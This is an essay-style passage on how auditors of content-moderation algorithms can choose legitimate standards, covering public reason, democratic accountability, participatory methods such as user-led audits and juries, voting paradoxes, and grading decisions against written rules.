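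The best reply is that a test can be useful without selecting a single standard. Public reason rules out the blasphemy rule, and it would also rule out a filter designed to protect Christians better than Muslims. If it permits thresholds of both 70 and 80 percent, the auditor can say so, and someone with the authority to choose can pick one. But this reply concedes a lot, because it means public reason often can't supply a pass mark.

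### Whether private companies owe public reasons

Public reason began as a theory of state power, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* explains that Rawls and several later philosophers tie the requirement of public justification to political coercion. A platform cannot jail anyone, and a Catholic forum can surely ban blasphemy on religious grounds. Binns accepts that governments may face stricter standards than companies, and points out that nobody protests when dating services sort people by gender and sexuality.

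Stone and Mittelstadt reply that private power needs justifying too. They define power as the ability to make unilateral decisions that affect other people's interests, which many companies clearly have. Consent can sometimes justify this power, but only if people know what they are agreeing to and have a reasonable alternative. Automated systems often meet neither condition, particularly for poor people, who tend to have fewer alternatives.

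They are concerned with new powers, such as the influence Northpointe gained over pretrial detention when courts began to use COMPAS. They don't conclude that every company needs new authority for everything it does, since an employer's power to hire, for example, already has a basis in law.

How much a company owes its users therefore seems to depend on how easily they can leave. A forum with 200 Catholic members owes very little to an atheist who dislikes its rules, while a platform where most of a country follows the news and argues about elections owes its users much more.

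Audits under the Digital Services Act are a special case because the European Commission can enforce their criteria with fines. Those criteria therefore need a public justification, even if a platform's house rules do not.

### Who counts as reasonable

Someone who enjoys abusing Muslims will reject the abuse rule, but hardly anyone would see that as a reason to drop it. Under public reason, a standard therefore has to be justified only to reasonable people. The danger is that whoever applies this test will dismiss people as unreasonable simply for disagreeing.

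The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a dilemma. If the definition excludes too few people, even a rule against racial discrimination may fail to be justified, because racists will reject it. If it excludes too many, a rule may be "justifiable to everyone" only because most of the people who object don't count. The philosopher Joseph Raz suspected that no position in between was stable.

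*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* (2025), a paper on when people may call an algorithm biased, counts a disagreement as reasonable only if it is rational, would survive flawless reasoning on both sides, does not come from one side having better evidence, and is not due to a lack of moral motivation. This definition does not mention equality, and the paper treats some libertarians as reasonable. But it suggests excluding libertarians who see nothing wrong with racial discrimination, partly because they reach that conclusion. Although the paper also gives independent arguments that discrimination is wrong, the example shows how easily one can define reasonable objectors in a way that already assumes the conclusion they object to.

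Rejecting an argument is different from excluding the person who makes it. A believer who wants a blasphemy rule that protects every religion equally is offering fair terms. The platform can reject this person's argument from God's will and still take their other objections seriously. A user who wants protection for one religion and freedom to abuse the rest is refusing fair terms. An auditor who sets aside a group's objection should say whether the problem is the argument or the group's refusal to accept fair terms.

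### Prejudices that everyone shares

Benton (2022), in *Why Moral Agreement is Not Enough to Address Algorithmic Structural Bias*, objects that shared values are not neutral. Public reason relies on liberal values such as toleration and freedom of conscience, which exclude people who want one faith to govern everyone. Many countries do not share those values, so a platform with users worldwide cannot assume that its users hold them. A whole society can also share a prejudice and recognise it only in hindsight. Benton therefore calls for audits of a society's implicit moral assumptions "from generation to generation".

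Benton gives the example of a user who posts that Allah is the only God and that all others are false. A platform whose standard is freedom of conscience might remove the post as a denial of other people's freedom. That would be a mistake, because people can believe that every other religion is false and still defend everyone's right to practise their own. Public reason restricts which arguments can justify binding rules, not what users may believe or post. Moderators could easily make this mistake, so an auditor should include such posts in the test sample.

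Benton's worry about shared prejudice is more serious. Two generations ago, a filter that removed affectionate photos of gay couples as indecent would have matched majority opinion in many democracies. A defender of public reason can reply that the test is what people could reasonably accept, not what most of them believe, and that gay people had excellent reasons to reject such a rule. This is the best reply available, but it is incomplete, because prejudice also affects whose reasons people find convincing.

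Benton admits that the method for auditing a society's values still needs working out. This audit would need a standard too, and the auditors would have to take it from values that somebody already holds. They could still use some shared values to criticise others, as people did when they appealed to equal liberty to oppose laws against homosexuality. Philosophers call a systematic version of this reflective equilibrium. In practice, an auditor could find out which groups have the most posts removed under a rule and ask their members what assumptions lie behind it.

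### Agreement for different reasons

People sometimes agree on a rule without agreeing on why it is right. A Christian might support the abuse rule because God made everyone in his image, a utilitarian because abuse causes misery, and a free-speech campaigner because abuse silences people. Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus, though he meant agreement on a whole conception of justice, which citizens would then use as a source of shared reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later "convergence" theorists hold that a single rule can be justified even if its supporters share no reasons for it.

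An auditor can use such an agreement without settling the deeper dispute, but the agreement may not hold in hard cases. Suppose the filter leaves up a cruel joke about a religion, and few of the religion's members will ever see it. The utilitarian and the campaigner may think that the joke does little harm, while the Christian thinks that it still degrades people. They agreed on the word "abuse" but not on what it covers. An auditor who relies on an overlapping consensus should therefore check that the parties also agree on worked examples.

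*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* applies the idea to software that looks for a serious eye disease in people with diabetes. Trained staff detect 90 percent of cases. The software detects every case in most patients, but only 97 percent in an ethnic group called M. A second version detects only 89 percent in group M. The paper considers what several theories of justice imply:

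| View of justice | 97% in group M | 89% in group M |
|---|---|---|
| Strong egalitarian: inequality is always wrong overall | Wrong to use, because it increases inequality | Wrong |
| Moderate egalitarian: inequality always counts against an outcome | In one respect wrong, though the benefits may outweigh this | Wrong |
| Prioritarian: benefits to the worst off matter most | May be justified, because group M gains too | Wrong |
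| Sufficientarian: everyone should have enough | Probably nothing wrong | Wrong, because care falls below an acceptable level |
| Libertarian: force and deception are wrong | Nothing wrong | Wrong, because patients expect at least the usual standard of care |

Using the 89 percent version on everyone is wrong under all of these views, so people can justifiably call it biased. The views differ on the 97 percent version. The paper's rule for such cases is that "the least demanding of the reasonable moral theories wins out", so an auditor should not call that version biased in the sense that implies a duty to fix it. The auditor could still report the gap between 97 and 100 percent.

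The argument for this rule is that making a moral demand of people who can reasonably disagree with it is authoritarian, because it replaces their judgement with somebody else's will. But the system's owner also exercises power. The paper also describes a bank whose software accurately predicts who will repay a loan but turns down more applicants from a minority that is poorer because of past and present discrimination. If an auditor stays silent because reasonable people disagree about justice, the bank's view prevails.

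The meaning of "least demanding" is also unclear in moderation. A stricter abuse rule demands more of people who post and less of the people they post about. If the term covers only demands on the platform, and people generally agree only on removing threats, the auditor can fail the platform for leaving up threats but not other abuse. That limited verdict is easy to defend, but it favours people who already wanted a lenient rule.

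### Fair procedure

People often accept a decision they dislike because they think it was made fairly, as most losing candidates do after an election. Stone and Mittelstadt explain this in terms of equal influence. In their view, the objection to power is that some people make decisions for others, and giving everyone equal influence over the decision removes that inequality.

A good rule may therefore still lack authority. In one of their examples, you would manage a friend's money much better than your friend does, but you have no right to take it over. A platform with a sensible abuse rule may likewise have no right to impose it.

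Stone and Mittelstadt argue that legislators and regulators should set general limits and leave technical decisions to experts. They compare this to insurance, where the state licenses companies and forbids discrimination but does not set each customer's premium. Aytac instead proposes boards of randomly selected citizens with authority over large platforms' algorithms. One advantage is that these boards would restrain companies without giving governments too much power over public debate.

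Not every procedure produces a decision. In the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's ideal discussion, everyone can take part free from coercion and challenge the agenda, and the discussion continues until all agree. An auditor with a deadline cannot wait that long. A procedure that ends in a vote can settle the abuse rule without agreement, and the losers are bound by the result but can campaign to change it. (Voting and deliberation raise problems of their own.)

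When a standard rests on procedure alone, a fair vote can produce an unfair rule. A citizen board in a very religious country might adopt the blasphemy rule by 60 votes to 40, and atheists would then have to follow a rule whose only basis is a faith they reject. Stone and Mittelstadt partly avoid this problem because they still require public reasons for constitutional essentials such as basic rights. That combination seems better than either approach alone, since it excludes the blasphemy rule but still lets the board choose between thresholds of 70 and 80 percent by vote.

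Real procedures also fall short of equal influence, because rich and well-organised people tend to have more say. Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a matter of degree, so an imperfect procedure can still give a standard some authority. An auditor who relies on such a procedure should find out who took part and whether the platform controlled the agenda.

### Standards settled by democratic politics

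Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency* (2025), rejects Binns's approach because it appeals to a standard beyond political dispute and so treats citizens as "passive recipients of justifications". Pamuk is mainly concerned with governments, and argues that officials who use an algorithm should publicly explain what goal they gave it, how it was trained to pursue that goal, and who gains and loses from its use. Pamuk calls this a system-level justification. The reasons can be partisan, and citizens judge them through hearings, protests, the press and elections.

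Pamuk borrows the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's distinction between forensic accountability, where someone checks conduct against an established norm, and agent-centred accountability, where an agent answers to the people it works for and they can decide what criteria to use. Most audits are forensic. Pamuk argues that a new algorithm can create winners and losers much as a new budget does, so existing law may not contain the standard people need to judge it.

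A British case supports this. In 2020 the UK government cancelled A-level exams, which decide many university places, because of the pandemic. It predicted grades with an algorithm that used each school's past results and students' rankings within their school. Almost 40 percent of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools had the biggest reductions.

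According to Pamuk, the algorithm had proper authorisation and did not discriminate by age, race, sex or religious belief. An audit against those criteria would have passed it. The public condemned it anyway because it seemed to favour private schools over state schools once again. That standard was political, and it was a good reason to object. After protests, the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned.

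Openness is not enough to settle such disputes. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm to help staff decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The county shared its methods and much of its data and commissioned outside evaluations, but researchers still disagree about whether the tool is biased against Black or poor families. Pamuk objects that officials never defended their value choices in a public forum that could reach the families most affected.

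Applying this approach to the abuse rule would require a legislature or regulator to define abuse, defend the definition in public and answer for its effects. A platform's executives could explain their own definition, but voters cannot remove them. If the sides could not agree, the winner of the political contest would set the standard, and its opponents could try to overturn it. An auditor would apply the current definition and state that it was a political choice.

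The result depends heavily on who has political power. In March 2025 the US State Department announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy of using AI to search foreign students' social media for support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. In the first month and a half, 1,400 visas were reportedly revoked. Pamuk rightly wants officials to explain how they defined "pro-Hamas" and how they weighed wrongly revoking a visa against missing a terrorist sympathiser. But the students have little political power to demand an explanation, because they cannot vote in American elections.

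A platform's users abroad are in a similar position when one country's parliament defines abuse for everyone. Pamuk sees political accountability as a supplement to court challenges and accepts that it sometimes fails. People without a vote have an especially strong claim to the kind of justification Binns describes, because they need reasons that hold regardless of who wins the next election.

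## Choosing criteria with the people affected

People who have no vote on a standard can still help write it. *Who Audits the Auditors* (2022), which draws on a survey of 152 people in and around algorithmic auditing, recommends directly involving the people a system is most likely to harm. There are several ways to do this, which give them very different amounts of influence.

| Method | What goes in | What happens | What comes out |
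|---|---|---|---|
| Expert mapping | A list of stakeholders' interests | Experts rate how much each measured feature matters to each interest | Failings, and the interests they threaten |
| User-led audit | One person's labels for about 20 posts | Software predicts that person's other labels | Places where the system departs from that person's view |
| Selected jury | Many people's labels and a choice of jurors | Software predicts how the jurors would judge a post | A verdict on each post |
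| Public deliberation | A sample of the public and some proposals | People read, discuss and answer a survey | Levels of support for each proposal |

### Mapping interests to measurements

In *The algorithm audit*, Brown, Davidovic and Hasan (2021) propose a tool for finding out how an algorithm harms people's rights and interests. The auditor describes how people use the algorithm and lists the interests of everyone it could affect, including society at large. The auditor then scores the algorithm on metrics such as accuracy, bias and transparency, and rates how relevant each metric is to each interest. In their example of an algorithm that grades school essays, whether students know what happens to their data is highly relevant to their privacy. Social bias in the grades is highly relevant to non-discrimination but has little relevance to privacy.

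The auditor then looks for metrics with a poor score and high relevance. For a moderation filter, part of the table might look like this:

| Stakeholder and interest | Catches abuse (score: good) | Treats dialects alike (score: poor) | Explains removals (score: poor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets of abuse: safety | High | Medium | Low |
| Speakers of a minority dialect: free expression | Low | High | High |
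| People who don't use the platform: freedom from harassment organised on it | High | Low | Low |

The table lists "medium" because a filter that misreads a dialect may also miss abuse written in it. An auditor who measured only how much abuse the filter caught would have approved the filter, but the table shows two problems for speakers of the dialect.

The table is less helpful when interests conflict. If the platform could treat dialects alike only by letting more abuse through, the table would show "high" on both sides, with no way to weigh them. Someone also has to decide what counts as a "good" score, and Brown and colleagues leave the scoring rules to later work. Experts can also fill in the whole table without talking to anyone listed in it, so they could miss what a dialect speaker might have told them, such as that an explanation is worthless if an appeal takes three weeks.

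Ordinary people may be able to make these ratings instead. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked 110 people recruited online to assess 13 government systems, with each person rating up to three. The participants distinguished sensibly between the systems, rating the risk of a mistake on a five-point scale at 4.33 for one that detects immigration fraud and 3.20 for one that optimises renewable energy. But about 37 percent of the variation in ratings came from stable differences between people, so the results depend partly on whom the auditor asks.

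Some of the answers are hard to use. In the same study, 90 percent agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being, and 49.5 percent agreed that algorithms should pursue only their main goals and disregard needs and well-being. Nearly 40 percent must have agreed with both. Jackson and colleagues suggest that "main goals" may have been unclear, which is plausible, but answers to a badly worded question could easily end up as a criterion. Participants also often recognised that a system might harm a group but did not choose that group as the one to protect first, so a list of threatened interests doesn't provide a ranking of them. The researchers had shown participants a video about AI bias and a worked example by a fictional social worker, which may have taught them what to worry about.

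### Letting one user audit the whole system

A user who dislikes a filter's decisions usually has only a handful of examples, which a developer can dismiss as isolated errors. To show a pattern, the user would have to label thousands of posts. *End-User Audits* (Michelle Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) presents IndieLabel, a web tool that reduces this work to about 20 labels. The team tested it on Perspective API, a widely used Google service that scores comments for toxicity.

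1. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The comments cover the whole range, with extra ones near the borderline.
2. The software predicts how the user would rate thousands of other comments. It relies on a large set of ratings by other people and looks for patterns, much as a film site does. If people who rated the first comments as you did also found another comment toxic, it predicts that you would too.
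3. The user picks a topic, such as comments containing a certain insult, and sees where Perspective's scores differ from the predicted ratings.
4. The user checks individual comments and writes a report for the developers.

Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes a tool that lets people audit several topics in about half an hour. Seventeen people without technical training tried it. They found problems that experts had already reported and some that had received less attention. For example, Perspective missed veiled hate and flagged slurs that marginalised groups had reclaimed.

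The standard in such an audit is one person's judgement, so 17 participants can apply 17 different standards. Some participants objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when people used it as an insult, while others wanted it removed altogether. Stanford HAI quotes Michelle Lam as hoping that developers will learn about such differences and then decide explicitly what position to build into their system. That would be better than deciding by accident, but the developers being audited would still make the choice.

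The software can also miss comments on which a user disagrees with Perspective. If it wrongly predicts that the user agrees, the comment never comes up as a problem. Users can notice the opposite mistake by looking at the comment. Missed disagreements are most likely for people whose views differ from those of everyone in the data, who are the people an audit most needs to hear from.

Eticas Foundation, which publishes guidance on auditing, objects that user-led audits shift the burden onto individuals who may lack the technical knowledge to build a case. IndieLabel partly addresses this objection because it requires no programming. But it still takes half an hour of unpaid work, and people who have two jobs and receive many abusive messages may be the least willing to do it. Auditors should therefore pay the people whose labels they want.

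In *Anyone Can Audit!*, Lam, Pan and colleagues describe a later public version that lets users send reports to a database of AI flaws. Google's Jigsaw unit has since announced the end of Perspective, the subject of *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026). Newer tools deal with generative AI. In *WeAudit* (2025), Deng, Wang and colleagues tested one with 45 users and 10 industry practitioners, aiming to help users describe harms in ways that developers could act on.

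### Choosing a jury

An auditor who wants one answer per post has to combine people's judgements. The usual method is to hire labellers and take the majority view, which implicitly gives the decision to whichever group has the most labellers. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, proposed choosing openly whose judgements count.

"Jury Learning" uses a dataset of 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. If a score of 1 or more counts as toxic, two raters of the same comment disagree 35.9 percent of the time. In jury learning, whoever runs the system assigns twelve jury seats, for instance three to Black women and two to conservatives. The software fills each seat with a random rater who fits the description, predicts how each would score a new comment, and averages the scores. It repeats this with 100 juries of the same make-up and takes the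 median result. It can also find the smallest change to the seats that would have reversed the decision.

Gordon and colleagues designed this method for building filters, but an auditor could also use the jury's verdicts as the right answers when testing a filter. The auditor could then report, for example, that the filter missed 12 percent of the posts this jury would remove, and readers could see who was on the jury and object.

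In the original experiment, 18 people who moderate communities on Discord or Reddit designed juries, and the researchers analysed 16 of these juries. The raters in the dataset were 74 percent White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the dataset's share of non-White people, and most moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation. The juries changed an average of 13.6 percent of a standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that divided the raters more than usual.

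This result shows that it can matter whose judgements a filter follows. However, the standard classifier was a different kind of model, so part of the 13.6 percent may come from the difference in models rather than the choice of jurors. Also, a changed decision can be called better only if there is already a standard for judging it.

### Whether a predicted juror speaks for a group

The evidence that a seat for a Black woman represents Black women is weak. In Gordon and colleagues' own tests, most of the improvement in predicting individual ratings came from information about particular raters. A standard model's predictions were off by an average of 0.90 points. Adding each rater's groups to the model reduced the error to 0.81, and also adding who the rater was reduced it to 0.61.

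*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly by training language models to predict people's ratings in five tasks, including judging offensiveness and politeness. Including age, gender, race and education improved predictions slightly when the model had already seen other ratings by the same people. The improvement was mainly for raters whose combination of traits was unique in the data, so the model was using the traits to identify individuals. For people the model had never seen, the traits made almost no difference.

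*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion. Its best model used richer combinations of traits and scored 0.725 out of 1 at predicting individual hate speech labels, against 0.608 for a model that learned each rater's habits without using traits. But the study split its data by text, so many of the same raters appeared in both training and testing, and a long enough list of traits could again have identified individuals. The results don't really conflict, and an auditor who wants a jury to represent people outside the dataset should give more weight to the test on unseen people.

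The software's accuracy also varies. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on five datasets, and jury learning was often among the second-best. It did much worse on the toxicity data that Gordon and colleagues had used. This may be partly because, in this comparison, only 40 percent of raters in that dataset overlapped between training and testing, compared with at least 85 percent in the others.

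Auditors can use a jury without predicting how its members would judge each post. A platform needs predictions because it handles millions of posts, but an audit can use a sample small enough for real people to label. If twelve jurors each label 1,000 posts at 20 seconds a post, the work takes about 67 hours in total, which is little for an audit of a large platform.

### Asking the public to deliberate

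Jurors in these systems never talk to one another, whereas deliberative polls are meant to find out what people would think if they discussed an issue together. The organisers recruit a cross-section of the public, survey them, give them briefing material, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. A control group that doesn't deliberate helps show whether the discussions changed anyone's mind.

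Meta has sponsored several of these forums. One on generative AI had 1,545 participants, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, and *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla et al., 2024) analyses its results. In November 2025, Meta and five other companies, including Microsoft and PayPal, consulted 503 people in India and the United States about AI agents (Meta, *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*).

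An article in Tech Policy Press reports that a recurring theme in two such forums was that people are open to many uses of chatbots as long as they are properly informed. An auditor could derive a criterion from this, such as "the system tells users that they are talking to an AI". But "properly" is at least as vague as "timely" in the Digital Services Act. Participants would have to discuss specific wordings, and probably specific numbers, before an auditor could use their answers as a pass mark.

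Other exercises have dealt more directly with the text of a standard. For Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 people draft principles for an AI model. OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave and compared their answers with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the behaviour it wants. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) says that people largely agreed with the Model Spec and that the company adopted changes where they did not. The survey therefore affected the rules, though OpenAI chose which changes to make.

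A deliberation about a law can be more useful to auditors because the law's proposals are already specific. In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab asked 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado about the proposals in Colorado's AI act, which covers algorithms that make decisions about people. According to *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the lab compared the results with control groups.

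Samples of this size can give a rough idea of majority opinion but not much more. Even if the 52 Coloradans were a random sample, an even split would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A minority that makes up 5 percent of the population would have around ten members in the national group and two or three in the Colorado group.

### When majorities contradict themselves

Counting votes has another problem, which would remain even with a perfect sample. Suppose a rule removes posts that both target a protected group and dehumanise the people they target. Three jurors consider a post that calls migrants a swarm. Juror 2 thinks that "swarm" is an ordinary metaphor, and juror 3 thinks that migrants are not a protected group.

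| | Targets a protected group? | Dehumanises its targets? | Remove? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Juror 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Juror 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

One majority of jurors finds that the post meets the first condition for removal, another finds that it meets the second, and yet a majority concludes that the post should stay, even though each juror's views are consistent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

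This can change the result of an audit even when the jurors and their opinions stay the same. Suppose a majority votes to remove 200 posts in a sample, and another 50 follow the pattern in the table. A filter that deletes those 200 posts and no others has a recall of 100 percent if the auditor counts votes on removal, and 80 percent if the auditor counts votes on each condition.

In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no voting method can have all four of these attractive features: it accepts any consistent set of opinions from the jurors, gives all jurors equal weight, decides every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone, and always reaches a complete and consistent result. An auditor has to give up at least one of them.

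The auditor could have the jurors vote only on the conditions and work out the answer from those votes. The platform would then remove the post and could tell the user why. But the auditor would be overruling two of the three jurors on what should happen to the post. Jurors who foresee this may also vote dishonestly. For example, Juror 2 could keep the post up by denying that it targets a protected group.

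If the auditor instead has jurors vote only on removal, the post stays, as most of them want, but they have no shared reason for keeping it. Moderators could not learn how to treat the next post about migrants from that decision. Jury learning works roughly like this, since its jurors give each comment a single toxicity score without saying which part of a rule it breaks.

Requiring a larger majority on each condition also prevents the contradiction. If more than three quarters of jurors accept each of two conditions, fewer than a quarter reject each one. Fewer than half can then reject at least one, so more than half accept both and want the post removed. On a jury of twelve, each condition would need ten votes. But a post would stay up even if nine of the twelve thought it met both conditions, so this rule favours people who want fewer removals.

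Discussion might help the jurors agree, but it takes time, and confident jurors may wear down the others. Often it is better to ask why they disagree. Jurors 2 and 3 dispute different conditions, and the written rule should settle whether migrants are a protected group, so that the jury only has to judge the language. If the rule includes migrants, juror 3 has to accept that the post meets both conditions, and a majority supports removal. If it excludes them, all three jurors should vote to keep the post. The jurors no longer have an equal say on every question, because somebody else decides whom the rule protects, but that person can at least defend the decision in public.

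For most audits, voting on the conditions seems better, because a criterion should give reasons that others can check. The auditor should choose the method before seeing any labels, because otherwise the choice could determine whether the filter passes.

### Who counts as affected

All these methods need a list of people to ask. A vote can't produce the first list, because someone would already have to decide who may vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Brown and colleagues define a stakeholder as anyone whom the algorithm could affect in its context. This definition works well for a checklist, but for a large platform it includes most of a country and many people outside it.

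Asking only current users is easier but worse, because it leaves out other people who are affected. If abuse has driven half the women off a forum, a survey of the remaining members might find that most are happy with the filter, partly because the unhappy ones have left. The survey would also miss anyone who was targeted by a mob organised on the forum but never had an account there.

Existing data also leaves people out. Some moderators in the jury learning study wanted more jurors with a particular combination of identities than the dataset contained, so the researchers had to drop an average of 4 percent of the seat descriptions. All the raters in Orlikowski and colleagues' five datasets were from the United States. A platform that used such data to judge posts in Nigeria or India would be relying on Americans to judge what Nigerians and Indians find offensive.

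The auditor can reasonably start with the people who have the most to lose and can least easily avoid the system. It can find some of them through removal logs and complaints, and they can name others. The auditor should then publish the list, including groups it could not reach. Gordon and colleagues suggest letting stakeholders contest the make-up of a jury, as parties to an American trial can contest the removal of a juror. This doesn't solve the boundary problem, but it lets people the auditor missed say so.

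### Outvoted minorities

Including a minority on a jury doesn't guarantee that it will affect the result. Suppose a post contains a coded insult that only the 10 percent of people in the targeted group recognise. If the auditor picks twelve jurors at random, the chance that a majority of at least seven recognise it is about 1 in 20,000. Reserving six seats for the group and filling the rest at random raises the chance only to 47 percent, because the six still need one more vote.

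Explaining the insult to the other jurors would probably help more than reserving seats, which is a good argument for discussion. Discussion works when the majority lacks information. If the majority understands the insult and doesn't mind it, the minority needs either more votes or a rule that votes can't override, such as a ban on threats.

Gordon and colleagues suggest changing the jury's makeup to suit the subject, so that more women judge comments about women. This could let a group censor criticism of itself. It also fails when a post concerns two groups. For a sermon against homosexuality, for example, believers and gay people both have a claim to the extra seats. The auditor could limit the problem by asking members of the targeted group what the words mean and how people use them, then letting the whole jury decide whether to remove the post. Even then, members of the group may disagree,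 as in the argument over the disability slur.

### Consultation without power

Companies paid for or organised many of these exercises, and they usually choose the questions. One of the two guiding questions for the 2025 forum on AI agents was "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?" This suits a product team, but it gives people who would rather not have AI agents in some parts of life no way to say so. Malkin and Alnemr, in a paper that The Living Library summarises, examine who commissions deliberative projects driven by big technology companies, what remit the projects have and what comes of them. Auditors should ask the same questions before they borrow a criterion from such a project.

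Companies have a reason to keep the final say, since they, and not 500 randomly chosen people, are legally responsible for their systems. Giving it up might even suit a company, and Gordon and colleagues warn that a platform could use a jury to avoid blame for its moderation. But a company can remain responsible and still promise in advance to adopt each recommendation or publicly explain why it won't. The Digital Services Act already requires platforms to do something similar with auditors' recommendations.

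An outside auditor can use the public's criteria without the company's consent. Michelle Lam points out that a third party could host user-led audits if it had a suitable dataset, although it would depend on public pressure to get anything changed. The company could object that it never agreed to the criteria and that the people who wrote them had no authority over it. That objection would be much weaker if a legislature had adopted the criteria.

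## Auditing decisions under rules that allow more than one answer

Even when everyone accepts a rule and the authority behind it, the rule may not settle every case. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, illustrated this with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the clear cases a rule's core and the debatable ones its penumbra.

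Moderation rules have both clear cases and borderline ones. The Reddit community r/AskReddit, where users ask each other questions, bans "questions seeking professional advice". Someone who describes chest pain and asks what to do clearly breaks the rule. But two careful moderators could disagree about whether "Doctors, which symptoms should nobody ignore?" breaks it.

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and fidelity to law*, replied to Hart that interpreters look for the purpose of a whole provision, not the meaning of single words. In Fuller's best-known example, a rule bans vehicles from a park, and local patriots want to put a military truck on a pedestal there as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but whoever wrote the rule probably didn't mean to keep out monuments. A case that looks clear from the wording can therefore be debatable.

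### What an agreement score mixes together

The usual way to score a moderation system is to measure how often it agrees with human moderators. Suppose moderators removed 100 posts, and a filter removed only 60 of them. Its recall is 60 percent, and a standard report would count 40 errors. But perhaps only 10 of the 40 posts it left up were obvious violations. Those particular moderators might have removed another 10 out of a habit that isn't in the written rules, and the last 20 might have fallen under a rule so vague that either decision was reasonable.

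A better filter would catch the obvious violations, but the moderators would have to settle the unwritten habit among themselves, and somebody might have to clarify the vague rule. The 60 percent score doesn't show which of these fixes are needed. It can also hide mistakes, because a filter that has learned a moderator's bad habits will agree with that moderator.

People label posts differently partly because they have different opinions, and partly because they make mistakes or change their minds. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to remove the mistakes and keep the opinions. It estimates each person's "primary label", the one they would choose most often if they labelled the same post many times without remembering their earlier answers.

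Let p be the chance that a label differs from the person's primary label. For a yes-or-no question, two labels from the same person on the same post will then differ with probability

r = 2p(1−p)

Researchers can measure r by asking people the same question twice, and then solve for p. If people contradict themselves 18 percent of the time, p is 10 percent. If a share q of the labels call a post toxic, the estimated share of people who really think so is

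(q − p)/(1 − 2p)

With p at 10 percent, if 30 percent of a post's labels are "toxic", the method estimates that about 25 percent of people consider the post toxic. If only 10 percent of the labels are "toxic", the estimate is zero, and the method treats all of those labels as noise.

The method then compares the system's decision with each person's primary label instead of a single majority verdict. On a popular dataset of toxic comments, developers had reported scores of 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gordon and colleagues calculated that even a system that always matched the majority could score only 0.73, because a large minority often disagrees. Experienced moderators of one popular Reddit community also disagreed about 29 percent of removed posts, according to earlier research that they cite.

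This was an improvement, but it measures how many people agree with a decision, not whether a rule permits it. If 40 percent of people would leave a post up, they may read the rule differently or dislike the rule. Gordon's later work on jury learning lets an operator choose whose opinions count, but it doesn't check decisions against written rules either.

### Grading decisions against the written rules

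In April 2026 two Reddit employees proposed to check exactly that. O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, use a language model as an auditor. It doesn't decide what should happen to a post. It checks whether someone could derive a proposed decision from the rules:

1. The audit model receives a post, Reddit's rules, the rules and past decisions of the particular community, and a proposed decision to remove or approve the post.
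2. It writes out its reasoning and cites a rule.
3. It states how much weight past decisions carry, and whether the rules would also support the opposite decision.
4. It grades the proposed decision.

The model has to cite a rule before it gives a grade, so that the grade is based on the rule. The made-up examples here illustrate the three grades under r/AskReddit's ban on seeking professional advice.

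| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robustly defensible | A rule directly and unambiguously authorises the decision | Removing "My chest hurts. What should I do?" |
| Plausibly defensible | The rules are ambiguous but could reasonably support the decision | Removing "Doctors, which symptoms should nobody ignore?" |
| Indefensible | No rule authorises the decision, or the reasoning uses ideas that the rules don't contain | Removing "What is your favourite soup?" |

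The Defensibility Index is the share of decisions that receive either of the defensible grades. The Ambiguity Index is the share for which the audit model finds that the rules would support the opposite decision. O'Herlihy and Català suggest targets of at least 90 percent for the Defensibility Index and at most 15 percent for the Ambiguity Index.

The audit covered more than 193,000 decisions that a moderation model had made about Reddit posts. A random sample contained 26,902 decisions from 398 communities, and a "balanced" sample of 19,899 included extra contested cases. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall, using the human moderators' decisions as the correct answers.

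| | Random sample | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Defensibility Index | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Ambiguity Index | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| Of posts that only the moderators would remove, share the model could defensibly leave up | 79.8% | 80.6% |
| Decisions that matched the moderators' but were indefensible | about 6% | 5.8% |

In the balanced sample, the moderation model and the human moderators disagreed 6,760 times. The audit model graded 1,311 of the moderation model's decisions in these cases as indefensible and the other 5,449, or 80.6 percent, as defensible. Some of the defensible decisions fell under rules that allowed either answer. In others, the moderation model followed the written rules while the humans relied on unwritten ones.

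The gap between 45.7 and 92.3 percent is misleadingly large because F1 ignores posts that the model and the moderators both leave up, while the Defensibility Index counts them. Suppose that, out of 1,000 posts, a model and the moderators both remove 20, the model alone removes another 20, and the moderators alone remove another 30. The F1 score is only 44 percent, although they agree on 95 percent of the posts.

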